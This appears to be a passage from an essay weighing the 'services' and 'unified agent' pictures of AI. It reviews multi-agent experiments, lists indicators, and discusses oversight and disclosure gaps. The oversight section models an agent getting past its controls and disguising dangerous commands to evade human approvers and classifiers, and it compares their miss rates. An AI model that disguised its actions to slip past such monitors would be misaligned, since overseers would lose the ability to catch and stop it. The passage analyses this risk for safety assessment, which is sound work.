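*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the 45% rule on customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies, with a language model playing the customer. It compared a single agent with a team running on the same model, made up of an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that read and changed the database, and an adviser on company policy. The researchers limited how much text the team could generate, based on what the single agent used. Over about 7,950 conversations, the team's success rate was 28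 points lower on average. In the two cases where the rule predicted that a team would help, the team's success rate was 13 and 22 points lower. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent while generating 5.5 times as much text, which would make a conversation 5.5 times as expensive if text were the only cost.

Part of the gap may come from this design. The orchestrator planned without a description of the database tools, and about three quarters of its orders to change a record were not carried out exactly as written. The researchers built a fix but didn't repeat the full experiment with it. In one case, switching to a different simulated customer turned a tie into a 10-point win for the team.

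The more interesting result for safety is that the team did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database. Drexler expects separate services to be useful partly because they can check one another, but the policy adviser in this experiment could only give advice. A component that could veto changes might do better, but the experiment didn't test one.

Teams seem to do well where each piece of work has a clear test. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that splits each problem into smaller goals and writes software along with a formal proof that the code is correct. Giving one copy of the system more computing remained better than starting a second copy until the first had made about 1,200 calls to the language model, compared with about 22 calls for agents that worked through the problem in sequence. Proofs may suit this approach because a computer can check each part. Much of a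 bank's work, such as deciding whether a customer's explanation is believable, has no such test.

These experiments bear on the likelihood of unified agents more directly than the adoption surveys do, but they have two large gaps. The components in the studies by Kim and by Yang and Shi were copies of general models, so the studies did not compare narrow specialists with a generalist. The tasks were also far shorter than the projects that raise concerns about unified agents.

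### The facts side by side

| Fact | Value the services picture expects | Value the unified-agent picture expects | Latest reading | Conclusion it would mainly change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How developers sell their most capable systems | Components for bounded tasks | Agents with broad goals and long runs | Both; half of Claude Code's working stretches lasted under about 45 seconds (early 2026) | How likely unified agents are, slightly |
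| Authority without approval | Grows for routine decisions | Grows for large decisions too | A person was involved in 73% of tool calls (early 2026); automatic checks became Claude Code's default in August 2026 | Where to direct oversight |
| Who decides when models work together | People or narrow matching software | A general agent | People fixed the workflow in 16 of 20 cases (2025) | Both, and more strongly if it lasts |
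| Share of new projects that go to agents | Mixed, with narrow models still gaining | Rising, with agents absorbing other projects | No direct measure; 40% of large firms were scaling agents (2026) | Which sectors to examine first |
| Several components against one agent on long tasks | About equal at similar cost | One agent clearly better | Depends on the task; one agent won in customer service (2026); nobody has tested very long tasks | How likely unified agents are |

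### When oversight should change but the odds shouldn't

The experiment with paid testers is an example of a fact that matters only for oversight. The earlier illustrative yearly risk from one frontier system, one in ten thousand, included a 10% chance that nobody stops the system once it has got past its controls. If a developer relied on staff approving each command as that last safeguard, and they missed dangerous commands as often as the testers did, the 10% would become about 86% and the yearly risk would rise to almost nine in ten thousand. With a classifier that misses 11% instead, the risk would be about 1.1 in ten thousand.

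The extrapolation probably overstates how well both safeguards would work, since the test used plainly dangerous commands and an agent trying to cause a catastrophe might disguise its actions. Even so, the developer would have good reason to change its controls, but someone 40% confident in the services picture would have no reason to change that figure.

Supplier concentration works in the same way. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. A flaw in one family could therefore appear in many products at once, as with the banks that shared a labeller. That is a reason to examine those three suppliers closely, whether customers use their models as bounded services or as unified agents.

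A finding can also change forecasts about future AI without helping anyone assess the systems in use today. If a single agent beat every team of components on month-long projects, unified agents would look more likely, because firms would have a commercial reason to build them. But a bank supervisor would learn nothing from that result about which of today's agents can move customers' money.

### What nobody publishes

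The largest gap concerns agents that developers use internally before release. The agent index covers only public products, and even for those, it found no public information for 135 of 240 safety entries. Only four of the 30 agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the underlying model. For internal agents, an outside evaluator would need to know which systems each one can reach, how much it can spend, which actions need a person's approval and how often that person refuses. Developers already have most of this information in their access settings and logs.

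Developers know less about their customers' agents. Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests from a business customer belong to the same job, so it doesn't know how long those agents run or what goals they have. Customers would have to supply records that group an agent's actions by task and identify who set the goal.

Stein counted 47 packages of tools that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, but the count doesn't measure how much money moved. In the study, part of a collaboration with the Bank of England, Stein proposes that financial regulators track agents' share of all transactions, whether their activity clusters in particular markets or times, and whether they tend to act alike. Stein also warns that counting tools will become less informative as general ones spread, because an agent with a browser can do almost anything a person can do online.

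For new projects, a supervisor could learn more from a short questionnaire than from another adoption survey. It could ask each bank how many AI projects it approved that year, how many were narrow models, how many were agents, and who or what can change each system without further approval. Suppose our bank had approved 20 narrow models and one agent, and the agent could change the thresholds of 60 existing models. From the project counts alone, the supervisor might conclude that little had changed, but the agent's ability to change those thresholds would be a reason to inspect it before any of the 20 new models.

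A fair comparison on long tasks would need week-long jobs, real narrow specialists as components, and equal total spending on each system. It should also report reliability separately from accuracy, as Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors have proposed for agent testing, according to the Berkman Klein Center. Testing two systems on 50 jobs, with three attempts at each job, would take 300 runs. At a hypothetical $500 a run, the computing would cost $150,000. Finding 50 realistic jobs whose results experts can judge would probably be harder than paying for the runs.
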